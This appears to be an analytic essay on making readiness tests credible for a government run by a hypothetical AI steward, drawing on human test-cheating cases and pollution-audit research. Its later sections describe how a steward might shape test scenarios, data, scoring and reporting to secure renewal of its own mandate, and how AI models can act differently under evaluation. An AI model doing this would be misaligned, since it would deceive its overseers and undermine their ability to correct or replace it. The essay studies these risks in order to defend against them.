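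Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score moves into a range where it no longer means what it used to. Among offices that decide 8 to 18 claims per caseworker, the faster ones probably have more experienced staff, but an office that reports 40 has probably stopped checking the claims.

The damage depends on how large the errors in the score can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, high scorers still tend to be better than low scorers, though by less than their scores suggest. If extreme errors are more common than extreme differences in ability, a higher score can mean lower ability among the top scorers. For example, if three of a ministry's 100 offices approve every claim unread, they would take the top three places, and a minister who held them up as models would spread the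 ministry's worst practice.

In causal Goodhart, the organisers' own actions break the link between score and ability, even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the offices that score highest in the first drill are those whose staff have years of experience with every kind of claim. The ministry then trains all its caseworkers on the 30 claims from that drill and uses similar claims the next year. Scores rise everywhere, but the staff handle other kinds of claims no better than before.

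Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goal differs from the organisers'. For example, a head of ministry might keep 50 specialists in practice and send only them to every drill, where each decides 30 claims a week. If the other 950 caseworkers could decide only 5 each, the drill result would be 30, but the average across all 1,000 would be 6.25. The benefits ministry in the earlier examples needed an average of 10 to keep waits tolerable through eight weeks without AI, so this would be a false pass.

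### Tests that people corrupted

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana houses about a third of America's long-range nuclear missiles, and the officers who would launch them take regular written tests. In early 2014, the Air Force disclosed that many had cheated. ABC News' *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014) reported that a ring of four officers was behind the cheating, which may have lasted from November 2011 to November 2013. The investigation implicated 100 officers but did not substantiate the allegations against nine of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) puts the number of officers with substantiated allegations lower, at 79.

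The officers wanted perfect scores because they believed nothing less would get them promoted. Many hoped to become instructors, a job that required perfect results, Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014) reported. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the missile command, blamed an emphasis on perfection throughout the force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force scandal*. The investigation found that leaders had pressed junior officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. It also concluded that no commander knew about the specific forms of cheating.

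In the summer of 2013, when dozens of officers allegedly cheated, scores were among the lowest of the year, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating*. Looking for unusually high scores would therefore not have exposed the cheating. The Air Force said some variation was normal because the test changed every month. *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*, also from Newstalk KGVO, reported that the cheating might never have surfaced without a separate drug investigation that began in California.

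The scandal shows that a government can make a test useless by tying promotions to the last few points. It doesn't prove that these officers were unfit for the job, since some may have known enough to pass honestly and cheated to get a perfect score.

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, faced mock attackers in a test with four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but anyone who had seen the simulations could have recognised each attack from its early events. The inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

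They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had replaced less prepared guards with the best ones and kept extra armed guards on standby, which could add six or seven defenders to a normal shift. Some guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated fatal shots.

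The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to confirm it. Two employees of the guard company, Wackenhut, denied leaking anything. They said the company trained guards to defend the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague could mistake good training for a leak. Their explanation doesn't excuse showing guards the simulations the day before, but good training can be hard to distinguish from coaching for a test. For example, a benefits ministry that practises handling its hardest claims is preparing sensibly for the loss of AI, but also for any drill made up of hard claims.

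The site manager became suspicious because there was a prediction to compare with the result. A ministry could make its own prediction by first testing a few randomly chosen caseworkers. If they decide 8 claims a week and the ministry then reports 20, the organisers should find out why the figures differ before announcing a pass.

Y-12 had a similar problem in 2012. After a real intrusion that year, inspectors found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard's patrol vehicle. The inspectors had sent the test to the site's main contractor to check its accuracy, because government officials often lacked the knowledge to check it themselves. The contractor forwarded it to the guard company, whose supervisors handed it out with the answers. The supervisors called it a training aid and denied any intent to cheat, which the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found hard to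 believe in its *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). A government that has relied on AI for decades may face the same difficulty, because the few people who still work unaided may be the only ones able to write a realistic test of that work.

Routine paperwork led US Army officers to file false reports. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes an earlier study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. They could complete at most about 86 percent of it. Officers could seldom admit this, so they reported that they had done everything. One captain recalled a nine-man squad in which the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another officer reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if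 anyone moved them.

The staff who received such reports often knew they were false. "We don't trust our compliance data," one officer at Army headquarters said. Wong and Gerras spoke to scores of officers but did not measure how common false reports were, and the officers may not have been typical. Still, units could not fit 297 days of required training into 256 days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory tasks. A government that orders every department to hold regular AI-free drills without providing extra time or staff should expect some to report drills that never took place.

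### The effect of being watched

People also change their behaviour when someone measures it, even if they break no rules. The US government monitors particles in the air, but many of its monitoring sites take a sample only once every six days, on dates published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution around 1,193 of these sites was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around sites that sampled every day, and it closed after a site shut down. Both findings make the weather and the working week unlikely explanations.

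The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days exceeded 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to cut pollution. If ministries behaved the same way, drills would give accurate results for those in no danger of failing but inflated results for those near the pass mark.

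Some organisations avoid bad readings by not measuring when they expect them. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether more than 1,300 American air-quality monitors tended to be out of action on days when local governments expected bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate was 33 percent lower on days with pollution alerts. A ministry could similarly avoid a bad result by postponing its drill whenever it was short of staff.

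Under the US programme that limits acid rain, if a power plant supplies too little data, the regulator fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent readings, according to an interview published by Resources. The equivalent for a ministry would be to record a cancelled drill at the ministry's worst recent score, so that it would have little to gain from cancelling.

Surprise inspections reduce preparation, but they don't stop people from trying harder once the inspectors arrive. American hospitals undergo unannounced inspections to keep their accreditation. Researchers studied patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They compared deaths among patients admitted during inspection weeks with deaths among those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

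In the weeks surrounding hospital inspections, 7.21 percent of patients died within 30 days of admission. The rate for inspection weeks was 0.12 percentage points lower after adjusting for differences between patients. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, with a margin of error from about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the rate fell by 0.38 points, or 5.9 percent of its usual level. The researchers found no significant change in infections or other safety measures, so it is unclear what staff did differently.

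More patients survived during inspection weeks, so the hospitals' improvement was real. But anyone who judged them by those weeks alone would think them slightly safer than they usually were. A switch-off test has the same bias, because it measures how well officials work while observers are in the office. The effect in hospitals was small, so it should not worry a ministry that passes by a wide margin. A ministry that barely passes could compare its result with records from accidental outages, when no examiner was present, much as Zou used satellites to check the official monitors.

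### Theatre without cheating

A test can be theatre even if every participant is honest. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for disasters that organisations had little idea how to control, such as a huge oil spill or a nuclear war. He called many of these plans "fantasy documents". They reassured the public and regulators that somebody was in control, but were based on little experience of anything similar. Planners often made up for this by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a version of a familiar one, and they could sincerely believe in the plans they produced.

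A ministry could easily write a plan for losing its AI steward by adapting its plan for a computer failure. The new plan would have a call list, a crisis team and a schedule for restoring services. It would do little to help officials who had working computers but no longer knew how to set a benefit rate.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. They do this because the systems leave records that an outsider can check, while good work may be hard to define or observe. Organisations respond by producing more records, and the audit reassures everyone whether or not the work improves.

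An audit of this kind would confirm that the ministry held its annual drill, that 94 percent of staff attended and that the minister signed the action plan. All of this could be true even if staff wrongly decided half the claims in the drill. The problem resembles isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution copies the form of a capable one, except that here the auditors contribute to it by choosing what to examine.

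Both accounts are easier to apply after a failure, because beforehand a fantasy document and a sound plan can look alike. But a reader can at least check whether the plan contains figures that a test could contradict, and whether anyone has tested them.

One defence of imperfect drills is that they are useful even when their scores are worthless. Staff learn where the paper forms are, and the head of payments meets the lawyer whose approval they will need in a crisis. The US Energy Department's policy is that tests of guards should train them as well as measure their performance. Health workers who had taken part in exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing felt better prepared than those who had not.

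This is a good argument for holding drills, but they benefit only the people who take part, and the benefit depends on what they practise. If a ministry sends the same 50 specialists every year, the other 950 caseworkers get no practice. Guards who know which building the attackers will choose can practise defending it, but not working out where the attack is coming from. Some reported training has no value. One captain told Wong and Gerras that a unit had gathered soldiers around a radio and told them, "Don't touch girls," to meet its quarterly requirement for training on sexual assault.

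A ministry can keep most of the benefit by separating practice from measurement. Everyone would take part in unscored drills, where staff could stop to ask questions and redo what went wrong. Examiners would separately test a random sample of staff and claims. The ministry should never cite drill attendance as evidence that it could govern without AI.

### Independent examiners

The best evidence on keeping examiners honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that many auditors reported what their clients wanted (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For one kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while independent measurements at the same plants showed that 59 percent did.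 Auditors reported readings just below the limit at 73 percent of the plants, compared with 19 percent in the independent measurements.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
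- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better firms. The plants also polluted 28 percent less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research network that includes the researchers who ran the experiment.

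The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution levels jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which is some evidence that those payments helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a flat fee does little good if a plant can secretly pay its auditor more and nobody repeats the readings.

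Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. In 2015 it began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees, but by 2019 it still had not introduced independent checks at the plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials instead reviewed the auditors' reports themselves. They gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have played a part. If Duflo and colleagues are right, the other parts of the package depend on the independent checks that Gujarat left out.

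Random assignment also can't stop examiners from doing other business with the organisation they examine. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of China, describes cities that signed separate contracts with the outside firms assigned to run their pollution monitors. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of the contracts. A government should therefore bar examiners from working for any ministry they test, for several years before and after the test.

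For a benefits ministry, the legislature's audit office could assign and pay the examiners, and a second team would repeat a fifth of their work without warning. If the examiners reviewed 1,825 claims, as in the earlier switch-off test, the second team would review 365. At two hours each, that is about 18 weeks' work for one official. Honest examiners would cost more than this staff time alone, though. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid, partly because the usual price was too low to cover the measurements.

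### Surprise, new scenarios and rewards

Organisers can also run tests unannounced, change the scenario each time or stop rewarding institutions for passing. Each remedy has a drawback, and none addresses every form of Goodhart's law.

| Remedy | Main cost | A problem it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examiners | Higher fees and repeat checks | Causal: the ministry still trains staff only on the kinds of claims it expects in the drill |
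| Surprise dates | Less time to warn and protect claimants | Extremal: offices can still reach record speeds by approving everything |
| New scenarios | Writing them, and scores that are harder to compare | Adversarial: managers can still send their best team |
| No reward for passing | Less reason to prepare | Regressional: a lucky score still looks like a good one |

Luck affects the result under all four, and only more tests can reduce it.

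More frequent measurement can also reduce gaming. Around sites that sampled the air every third day instead of every sixth, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which could have been due to chance. Some gaming remained around sites far from any daily monitor. Sampling more often also costs more. An official estimate from 1993 put the annual cost of a site at $21,000 for sampling every sixth day and $41,000 for daily sampling.

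A surprise switch-off test across a whole ministry could put claimants at risk. The organisers could instead announce a three-month period and draw the test date within it by lot. The team for urgent cases and the money for provisional payments would have to be ready throughout, which is expensive. A surprise test costs much less in a single office, because other offices can take over its urgent claims.

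The test date should also determine who takes part. After learning that guards had been on standby for tests, managers at Oak Ridge began taking a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. A ministry could likewise use its staff list from a randomly chosen hour, so that a specialist team couldn't replace the usual staff.

There is much less evidence for changing the scenarios, but staff can't memorise the answers to claims they have never seen. A live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 even without a new scenario every time, and results from different scenarios are hard to compare. If scores fall from 14 claims a week to 11, the staff may have got worse or the claims may have got harder. Organisers can adjust for difficulty by including the same 40 secret claims in every set of 200, as exam boards do with repeated questions.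 This works only if the 40 stay secret, and the 2012 test at Y-12 reached the guards within days.

The Malmstrom case is the best argument against rewarding high scores. Wong and Gerras advise leaders to aim for full compliance but accept reports of only 85 percent in some areas. But if the result has no consequences, a busy department head has little reason to spend money on practice.

In Gujarat, researchers paid auditors bonuses for accurate reports rather than favourable ones. A similar compromise would be for a government to ask each head of department to predict the drill result and pay a bonus for a close prediction. Heads would then have less reason to exaggerate, although one who predicted 9 claims a week could tell staff to slow down to match it.

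Some officials may want to fail the test because they like working with AI or hope a bad result will persuade voters to renew the steward's mandate. Independent examiners would detect wrong decisions, but they might not notice people deliberately working slowly. To check for this, the organisers could pay a random group of caseworkers for each correct decision. If that group decides 18 claims a week while its colleagues decide 9, the low score reflects a lack of effort more than of skill.

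## When the AI helps to design or judge the test

An AI steward that did much of a ministry's work could influence every stage of a readiness test, from choosing the scenario to announcing the result, whereas the ministry's managers can distort only the stages they control. Officials might well ask the steward to help, because it could draw on the files better than anyone and write hundreds of scenarios in an afternoon.

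### AI in today's exercises

Some armed forces already use AI this way. In 2026, the US Air Force's 732nd Air Mobility Squadron in Alaska held ARCTIC BRIDGE, a tabletop exercise it had used Google's Gemini to adapt from another squadron's exercise to suit the Arctic. EIN Presswire's *732 AMS leverages artificial intelligence to enhance Arctic TTX* describes the result as a list of scenarios unique to the location. Participants had to plan for a 179-day surge averaging up to 70 aircraft movements a day, with problems such as broken forklifts and aircraft faults.

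Victoria Pillitteri, a security engineering manager at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, says AI also helps the US government model and simulate the loss of the electrical grid so that it can plan for it (MeriTalk, 2026).

AI is a reasonable tool for both jobs, because people can check the results. Someone who has worked at an air base for years can tell whether a broken forklift would matter there. An exercise about losing the AI itself is harder to check, because somebody has to list everything the ministry relies on the AI to do, and after twenty years the only complete list may be the AI's.

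### Where a steward could influence the result

A steward could push the result in either direction at each of seven stages.

| Stage | Towards a pass | Towards a failure | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Mostly simple claims | Several rare disasters at once | Statisticians with records of past claims |
| Supplying data | Unusually complete files | Files with missing pages | Employers and claimants who hold the originals |
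| Training staff beforehand | Practice on the claims in the test | Practice on work the test leaves out | Examiners who set unfamiliar claims |
| Setting the date | A quiet month, just after the steward has cleared the queue | The busiest weeks of a recession | Anyone with past claim figures |
| Leaving tools and instructions | Answers worked out in advance | A manual that nobody can follow | Examiners who change a rule during the test |
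| Scoring | Credit for repeating the steward's mistakes | Correct decisions marked wrong | Experts who decide the claims afresh |
| Explaining the result | Emphasis on short waits | Emphasis on the backlog | Journalists and opposition parties with the raw figures |

The choice of claims can decide the result. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits ministry need three hours for a simple claim without AI and seven for a complicated one. If half the test claims are complicated, each caseworker decides 8 in a 40-hour week, and the ministry fails the eight-week test, which requires 10 a week. If only a fifth are complicated, the same caseworker decides 10.5 and the ministry passes. A statistician could find the problem by comparing the test claims with last year's, unless the steward had also decided which of last year's claims to label complicated.

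Tools and instructions are harder to judge, because a good manual is part of unaided capacity if staff understand it and can keep it up to date. But the steward might leave a table listing the correct payment for every type of household. Caseworkers would then decide claims quickly and accurately with hardly any judgement of their own, and the table would become useless as soon as the legislature changed a rate. Examiners can tell the difference by changing a rule halfway through the test and asking staff to revise the instructions themselves.

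Scoring requires correct answers, and it would be convenient to use the steward's own decisions. Suppose those decisions are wrong in 3 percent of claims, staff are wrong in a different 4 percent, and the ministry tolerates 5 percent. The staff should pass, but they fail because they disagree with the steward on 7 percent of claims. Now suppose the staff learned the work from the steward and repeat its mistakes as well as making their own. Their true error rate is 7 percent, but they pass because they disagree with the steward on only 4 percent of claims. The blind re-check of sampled claims described earlier would reveal either problem, but only if the experts worked from the original documents and had learned the work from someone other than the steward.

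An accurate result can still be explained in a misleading way. In the two-week switch-off test described earlier, nobody waited more than about 5.6 days, and the backlog grew by 4,000 claims a day. A steward could tell the public only one of these facts without lying. Examiners should publish the figures before the steward comments on them.

### What a steward could gain

A steward whose aims included staying in office could benefit from either result. A failed test just before a vote would make refusing renewal look dangerous. An easy pass ten years earlier would reduce demands for regular practice and a larger reserve of trained staff, and by the time of the vote the ministry might really be unable to cope without the steward.

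Both strategies could backfire. A failure long before the vote might persuade the government to hire and train thousands of caseworkers, while a pass just before it might persuade people that they could safely refuse. Such a steward would do best with passes in the early years and a failure near the end. But honest tests would produce the same pattern if officials were gradually losing their skills, so no one could tell from the record alone whether the steward had interfered.

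A steward with no interest in power could distort the test too. If the government rewarded it for the ministry's readiness scores, it might learn to raise them by choosing easier claims for the test. A steward trained to protect the public from hardship might recommend a short test in a quiet month, with urgent cases exempt. Each recommendation would be reasonable, but together they would make a pass likely regardless of the staff's ability. The same concern could instead lead the steward to stop the test at the first missed payment, and stopping would count as a failure.

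Institutions can also lose the ability to check a steward without anyone intending it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and gradually remove it. In the simulation, giving people ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing attention for high-impact problems postponed irreversible loss from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data about governments, so they don't predict how long a real ministry has. The paper's more useful point is that people need expertise to run safeguards, so the safeguards weaken as the expertise disappears.

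### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of readiness only to the extent that ready ministries pass more often than unready ones. Imagine 200 ministries, of which 100 could cope without AI and 100 could not. An honest test passes 90 of the ready ones and 20 of the unready ones. If we know only that a ministry has passed, the probability that it is ready is

*90 / (90 + 20) ≈ 82 percent*

Before the test it was 50 percent, so the pass is informative. Now suppose the steward shapes the test so that 80 of the unready ministries pass. The probability falls to

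*90 / (90 + 80) ≈ 53 percent*

The ministry has still passed, and the published report may look exactly the same, but people have learned almost nothing.

The table adds a test that the steward has shaped to produce failures.

| Test | Ready ministries that pass | Unready ministries that pass | Chance of being ready after a pass | Chance of being ready after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
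| Shaped towards passing | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Shaped towards failing | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

In the last row, a failure lowers the probability of readiness only from 50 to 44 percent. A government that treated this failure as seriously as an honest one would greatly overestimate the danger of refusing renewal. A pass on the same test is fairly good evidence of readiness, because few unready ministries could pass it.

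People will seldom know whether the steward has shaped the test. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that it has biased the test towards passing, they should expect 35 of the 100 unready ministries to pass. This is a quarter of the 80 that would pass with the bias plus three-quarters of the 20 that would pass without it. They should then be 72 percent confident that a ministry that passes is ready.

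Repeating a test that has been shaped towards passing adds little confidence. A second pass raises confidence only from 53 to 56 percent, whereas two independent passes on the honest test would raise it to 95 percent. The earlier calculations about long runs of passes therefore apply only if the tests are honest.

Even odds that a ministry is ready may also be too optimistic after decades of stewardship. If only one ministry in five is ready, a pass raises confidence that a ministry is ready to 53 percent with the honest test and 22 percent with the one shaped towards passing.

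All these rates are invented, but a government could estimate the real false-pass rate by giving the test to people it knows are unready. For example, it could mix teams of untrained recruits with the ministry's own teams and hide from the steward which were which. If most of the recruits passed, the government would know the test was too easy without having to find out how it became so.

### The steward as examiner

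There is a serious case for letting a trustworthy steward run the test anyway. Human examiners miss things, and some already struggle to understand what AI does. According to MeriTalk, Rob Karas of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that three testers, each with 20 years' experience, could not work out how an AI had produced one of its results. A steward could examine every decision instead of a sample. It could also identify which kinds of claim each caseworker got wrong and assign practice on them, so it might teach caseworkers to work unaided much faster than human trainers could.

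People want the capacity partly as protection in case the steward turns out to be untrustworthy. If they take the steward's word that they have this protection, they are assuming the honesty that the test was supposed to make unnecessary. They could first give the steward trial tests whose correct results they already know. But good behaviour in the trials might not last, because AI models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. This was demonstrated in joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which also produced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

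This objection matters less to some voters than to others. A voter might think the steward perfectly honest and still want to refuse renewal so that people govern themselves. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. That voter can sensibly accept the steward's report on whether the ministry is ready, but a public test also has to be credible to voters who suspect the steward of deception and so can't rely on its report.

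The steward's help is easier to accept in training caseworkers than in judging them, because independent examiners can detect bad training by testing the caseworkers without the steward. If the steward does the judging, the government needs other examiners to catch its mistakes, and those examiners could judge the caseworkers themselves.

### Whether people can check a more capable AI

Rost doubts that people could reliably oversee an AI far more capable than they are. Legislators can oversee a central bank even if they don't follow all of its reasoning, because they can question its leaders, see whether inflation is on target and help choose who runs it next. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that with an AI steward they would all weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge the steward's performance for themselves. Adding more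 human examiners would not help much if none of them could recognise a misleading scenario.

Choosing measures to evaluate a steward is also difficult, because the steward may understand better than anyone whether the measures capture what people care about. A ministry might test speed, accuracy and waiting times without realising that none of its staff could forecast next year's costs. The steward might know this and still leave forecasting out of the test.

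Rost's argument is stronger against evaluating the steward's own policies than against evaluating officials. People don't need to follow a superintelligent AI's reasoning to count late payments or see whether an official can explain a decision. They can check what is in the test fairly well, but they are likely to miss what the steward has left out. That is a good reason to have other people write some of the scenarios.

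In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) looks for signs of the same problem in six existing ways of governing AI. One concerns COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The developer keeps its method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if they had access, so disclosure would solve much of that problem. Disclosure helps less with more capable AI that can game its own evaluation or take part in its own governance, as a steward would if it helped to write a readiness test.

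The pattern is tentative, since Rost developed the framework and made all the ratings alone. The most capable AI systems in the sample also tend to operate under weaker rules, so the problem may be poor institutions rather than a gap in ability. If weak rules are the cause, better safeguards could help a lot. Rost rates accountability as strong in the US system for approving AI medical devices, where regulators can still assess most of the devices and withdraw them from sale.

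### Keeping the steward out of the test

A government could start by keeping AI out of exercise control, so that the steward could not write scenarios or score answers directly. The team would work more slowly and produce fewer scenarios, which is acceptable for a test held every year or two. A bigger problem is that its members would still get much of their information about the ministry from the steward, which might also have trained them. The team should therefore include people who learned the work elsewhere, and should collect some records directly from claimants, employers and banks.

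Drawing scenarios by lot prevents the steward from choosing which ones the ministry faces, but the draw can only pick from the scenarios someone has written. If the steward writes 100 and omits the ten that would cause the most trouble, the draw will never select those ten. Having outsiders write a fifth of the scenarios gives only limited protection, because a draw of three from a pool of 100 has a 51 percent chance of including none of the outsiders' 20. It would be better to have two separate pools and always draw at least one scenario from the outsiders' pool. The organisers should hold the draw in public, after staff have finished training.

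Other people should also review the test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar review, in which an outside research group will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and other behaviour. Reviewers of a readiness test could ask which government functions it leaves out and who decided that.

Foreign examiners would be useful if their country still did more of the work without AI. A caseworker from such a country would quickly notice if nobody in the ministry could explain a decision. But the examiners would need time to learn the local rules, and their government might have its own reasons to want the steward kept or removed. If both countries used the same steward, hiring them would add very little independence.

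Domestic rivals have a simpler motive. An opposition party that wanted to end the mandate would look for signs that the steward had made the test too difficult, while supporters of renewal would look for signs that it was too easy. Neither side would be impartial, but each would have a reason to find distortions that the other ignored, and both would need access to the same files.

A second AI might detect things that no person could. It could compare the test claims with millions of past ones, or solve the scenarios and report which assumptions mattered most. If it prevented three-quarters of the extra false passes that a steward had created, the number of unready ministries that pass would fall from 80 to 35, and confidence after a pass would recover from 53 to 72 percent.

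That benefit depends on the second AI making different mistakes. Two systems from different companies may have been trained on much the same data and miss the same problems, so confidence could remain near 53 percent. If the second AI is a candidate to replace the steward, it could also gain from a test that made refusal look safe. Rost suggests that any workable plan for a governing AI would need several AIs to check one another. For a readiness test, the second AI should report specific problems that people can verify, such as claims missing from the sample, but should not decide who passes.

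### Publishing results the steward can't veto

None of these safeguards helps the public if the steward can suppress the findings. The terms that AI companies agreed with outside assessors in late 2026 are the nearest precedent.

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, which ran the trials of software developers described earlier, roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in the company's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish.

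OpenAI's terms were narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

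Access to staff was also disputed. If OpenAI employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. If a steward had a similar list for a readiness test, the list could leave out the caseworker who knew that the practice claims had come from the test.

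Even without a veto, redactions can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely reported its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the evidence could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risks that worried METR.

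That is a plausible reason for secrecy at an AI company, but a benefits ministry has much less it needs to keep secret. It could publish the test claims and scores with personal details removed, and withhold only the scenarios it planned to reuse. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders need the evidence as well as the verdict because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control. Measuring unaided capacity has no settled method either, so an examiner's verdict alone should not persuade anyone.

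Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, and as recently as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors published, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. A steward should have neither power. A government could have the legislature's audit office assign examiners at random and pass a law requiring them to publish on a fixed date.

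The audit office would have to be independent too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An audit office that used the steward to analyse its data and draft its reports would not meet that standard.

### Legitimacy laundering

Some critics would object to any readiness test in which a steward took part, however good the safeguards. They could call it legitimacy laundering, meaning that a process that looks like public consent makes power seem properly authorised when people have no practical way to refuse consent. Rost doesn't use the phrase but similarly argues that democratic authorisation becomes nominal when people can't meaningfully contest what the governing AI does.

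Human oversight of today's AI has a related problem. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI decision systems sound safe without examining what the human does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and that some overseers become scapegoats for failures they had little power to prevent. A minister who signed a readiness report written by the steward could easily become such a scapegoat.

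*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) helps explain why the public might accept such a report. In its account, people's recognition of authority depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable. A readiness test can create all three appearances even if no caseworker can decide a claim without AI. The report gives reasons, the minister's signature gives it an author, and a legislative hearing lets people ask questions.

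The laundering argument can rule out too much, however, because it also applies to human governments, which run the elections that keep them in office and publish the statistics voters use to judge them. Most people still accept that some elections are fair, and they judge by whether opponents can inspect the count, whether journalists can get the figures and whether governments sometimes lose. A steward could be judged the same way, though Rost would reply that this is harder when the steward is far more capable than everyone checking it.

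It can also become impossible to refute. If a pass is treated as laundering and a failure as manipulation, no result could count in the steward's favour, and improving the test would be pointless. Rost considers a similar objection, that his own framework might seem to guarantee a negative result because it applies standards from democratic theory to an AI defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent AI ever had a chance of passing.

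Critics can avoid the problem by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, they might agree to accept a pass if outsiders wrote the scenarios, a public draw chose among them, experts who had never worked with the steward scored the answers, and most teams of untrained recruits failed the same test.
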